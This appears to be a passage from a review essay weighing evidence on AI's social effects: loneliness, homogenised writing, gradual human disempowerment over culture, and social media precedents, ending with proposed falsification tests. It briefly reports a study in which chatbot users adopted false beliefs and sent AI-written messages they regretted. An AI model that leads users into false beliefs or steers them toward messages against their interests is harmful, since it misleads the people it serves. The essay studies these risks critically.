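Trials of AI companions can seem to contradict this one because they use a different comparison. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness, about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment, texting a human peer every day helped more than texting a chatbot. Talking to a chatbot could easily help more than spending the evening alone but less than talking to a friend.

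### Better stories that resemble one another

Research on writing provides the clearest example of a group effect. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from an AI model improved individual stories but made them more similar. A trial that scored each story separately would have shown only the benefit. Padmakumar and He likewise found that essays became less varied when people wrote them with a model trained to follow instructions.

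Writers in such experiments usually share a task and an assistant, which may exaggerate the similarity. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) addresses this by comparing writers who have no AI, one general assistant or two specialised ones. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) criticises most research for comparing text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people. This comparison reveals little about a student who asks for suggestions and rejects half of them.

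Outside the laboratory, *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that traces of authors' native languages in research papers have weakened since AI writing tools arrived. When the researchers had a model rewrite every abstract, the traces weakened much further, but they call this an upper bound because real authors use AI selectively. The change isn't clearly a harm, since a Korean scientist, for example, may be glad that reviewers find it harder to guess her native language.

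A narrower range of ideas would be more worrying than a narrower range of styles. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research in which scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, while science as a whole covered a narrower range of topics. Ambitious scientists may have adopted AI first, and they may also prefer fashionable topics. Even if AI did cause the narrowing, people would still be choosing the topics, so it would fall short of the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

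### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described because they leave out mechanisms that have shaped earlier technologies. The scenarios include feedback that reinforces the decline but none that slows it. They include little conflict or organised resistance, such as the machine-breaking by English textile workers in 1811–12 or the Hollywood writers' strike over AI in 2023. They also assume that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere, although the United States, the European Union and China have very different institutions.

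The first two criticisms are a little too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect competitors who accept AI to displace those who resist it. The English textile workers fit this argument quite well, since by Jedlička's own account such revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact. The two sides disagree about whether resistance or competition will be stronger, and historical examples chosen by either side can't settle that.

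Jedlička's account is also hard to test. He allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them, so neither a smooth decline nor a revolt would refute him. But if he is right that countries will adopt AI at different speeds, researchers will be able to compare similar countries with different amounts of exposure, which they largely couldn't do with smartphones.

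The theory is also hard to test because people may act on its warnings. If the warnings persuade governments to keep people in important roles, human influence may hold up and the theory will look wrong. Its supporters would need to predict what happens in places that don't act.

### Social media as a precedent

Sahoo argues in *Memetic Capture* (2026) that cultural disempowerment is "self-concealing". Culture shapes what people want, so people whose culture AI has changed may be happy with the result. Taken literally, this argument treats contentment as a symptom, so no survey showing that users are satisfied could count against it.

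The evidence for self-concealment is mixed. In Sharma's study, users who adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them, and risky conversations got more approval than average. But users who sent messages Claude had written sometimes regretted it immediately. People can evidently also dislike a technology that helped to shape them, since about half of the young Americans in the Harris Poll, who had grown up with social media, wished that nobody had invented X or TikTok.

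Sahoo also treats the harms of social media as an established precedent, writing that its algorithms have "already demonstrated" that they can radicalise politics, shift elections and erode trust across whole societies. The sources for this are a book and a book chapter from 2014, which can't cover the rest of the decade. In 2025, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who take the possible harms seriously, described research on social media's causal effects as inconclusive. Trust among Americans was already falling decades before social media existed.

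The evidence on elections, for example, is unsettled. In a trial during the 2020 American election, people who left a Meta platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the many outcomes tested. *The Risks of Industry Influence* points out that Meta's researchers had used looser standards when reporting benefits, and that Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the time of the election research. These are good reasons not to treat the result as proof that Facebook has no effect on voting, but they don't show that it has one.

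Sahoo's most useful proposal is an index of human influence over culture. It combines the share of popular works that people make, the share of decisions about what to distribute that people control, the share of social time that people spend with other people, and the diversity of what AI produces. Researchers could start measuring some of these now. But the index mostly measures how far AI has spread, so it would fall as AI spread, even if everyone benefited. The score also depends on how these measures are weighted, as Putnam's total stock of social capital does. Sahoo would let citizens' assemblies set the weights, so two countries with identical figures could get different scores.

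### How much evidence is enough to start?

Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, think research on products like these is too slow because researchers often have to prove that a technology causes harm before anyone will test a safer version. They would study harms and test safer versions at the same time, under a system they call "minimum viable evidence". A panel of experts, affected people or members of the public would decide how much evidence justifies starting a test. The panel would require less evidence if a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret.

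Liu's results, for example, might justify trying a chatbot that gives pupils hints before answers, but not banning chatbots from schools. If pupils who used the hints-first version later did better without help, the trial would have tested both the remedy and the suspected harm. The risk is that evidence strong enough only to start a trial will be used to justify permanent rules. A panel could guard against this by including a comparison group and deciding beforehand what result would end the policy.

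Orben and Matias also want public registries where people can report harm from technology. Their article opens with Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. An inquest attributed her death to depression and the negative effects of online content. A registry could reveal a pattern in cases like hers. It would be much less useful for diffuse harm, such as essays becoming more alike, because people wouldn't report it.

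Mansfield and colleagues propose slower and more thorough preparation. They want a shared set of measures that includes possible confounders such as poverty, a list of harms ranked by severity, regularly updated reviews, and a clear scale for grading evidence. They also want researchers to ask how young people use AI before assuming that it harms them, because total hours of AI use would be even less informative than total screen time.

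Mansfield and colleagues would mostly do interviews and observational studies before large trials, whereas Orben and Matias would run both kinds of study at the same time. Running them together seems better for products that change every few months, provided the trials test specific features. A trial that only asked people to use AI less would repeat one of the main mistakes of social media research.

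Researchers could test the main claims along the lines below. The numbers are illustrative, and supporters of a claim could choose others if they did so before seeing the results. The last test doesn't fully answer Sahoo, because AI might also change what people prefer. Researchers would therefore need to repeat it in countries that adopt AI at different speeds.

| Claim | Measure | Result that would count against it |
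|---|---|---|
| Regular AI help weakens unaided skills | Unaided test scores a month after a school year in which chance decided which classes used AI | AI classes score no more than 0.05 SD lower, in a trial precise enough to rule out a bigger gap |
| Relying on AI weakens people's judgement | How often people spot planted errors in advice after six months with an ordinary assistant, one that asks for their own view first, or none | All three groups spot errors about equally often, in a similarly precise trial |
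| AI makes ideas more alike | Range of topics and arguments in fields that adopted AI early and late, starting before chatbots spread | The range shrinks no faster in the early fields |
| AI's growing role weakens human influence over culture | AI's share of popular films, music and news, and how well the preferences people state on reflection predict what spreads | AI's share passes half, and those preferences still predict what spreads as well as before |
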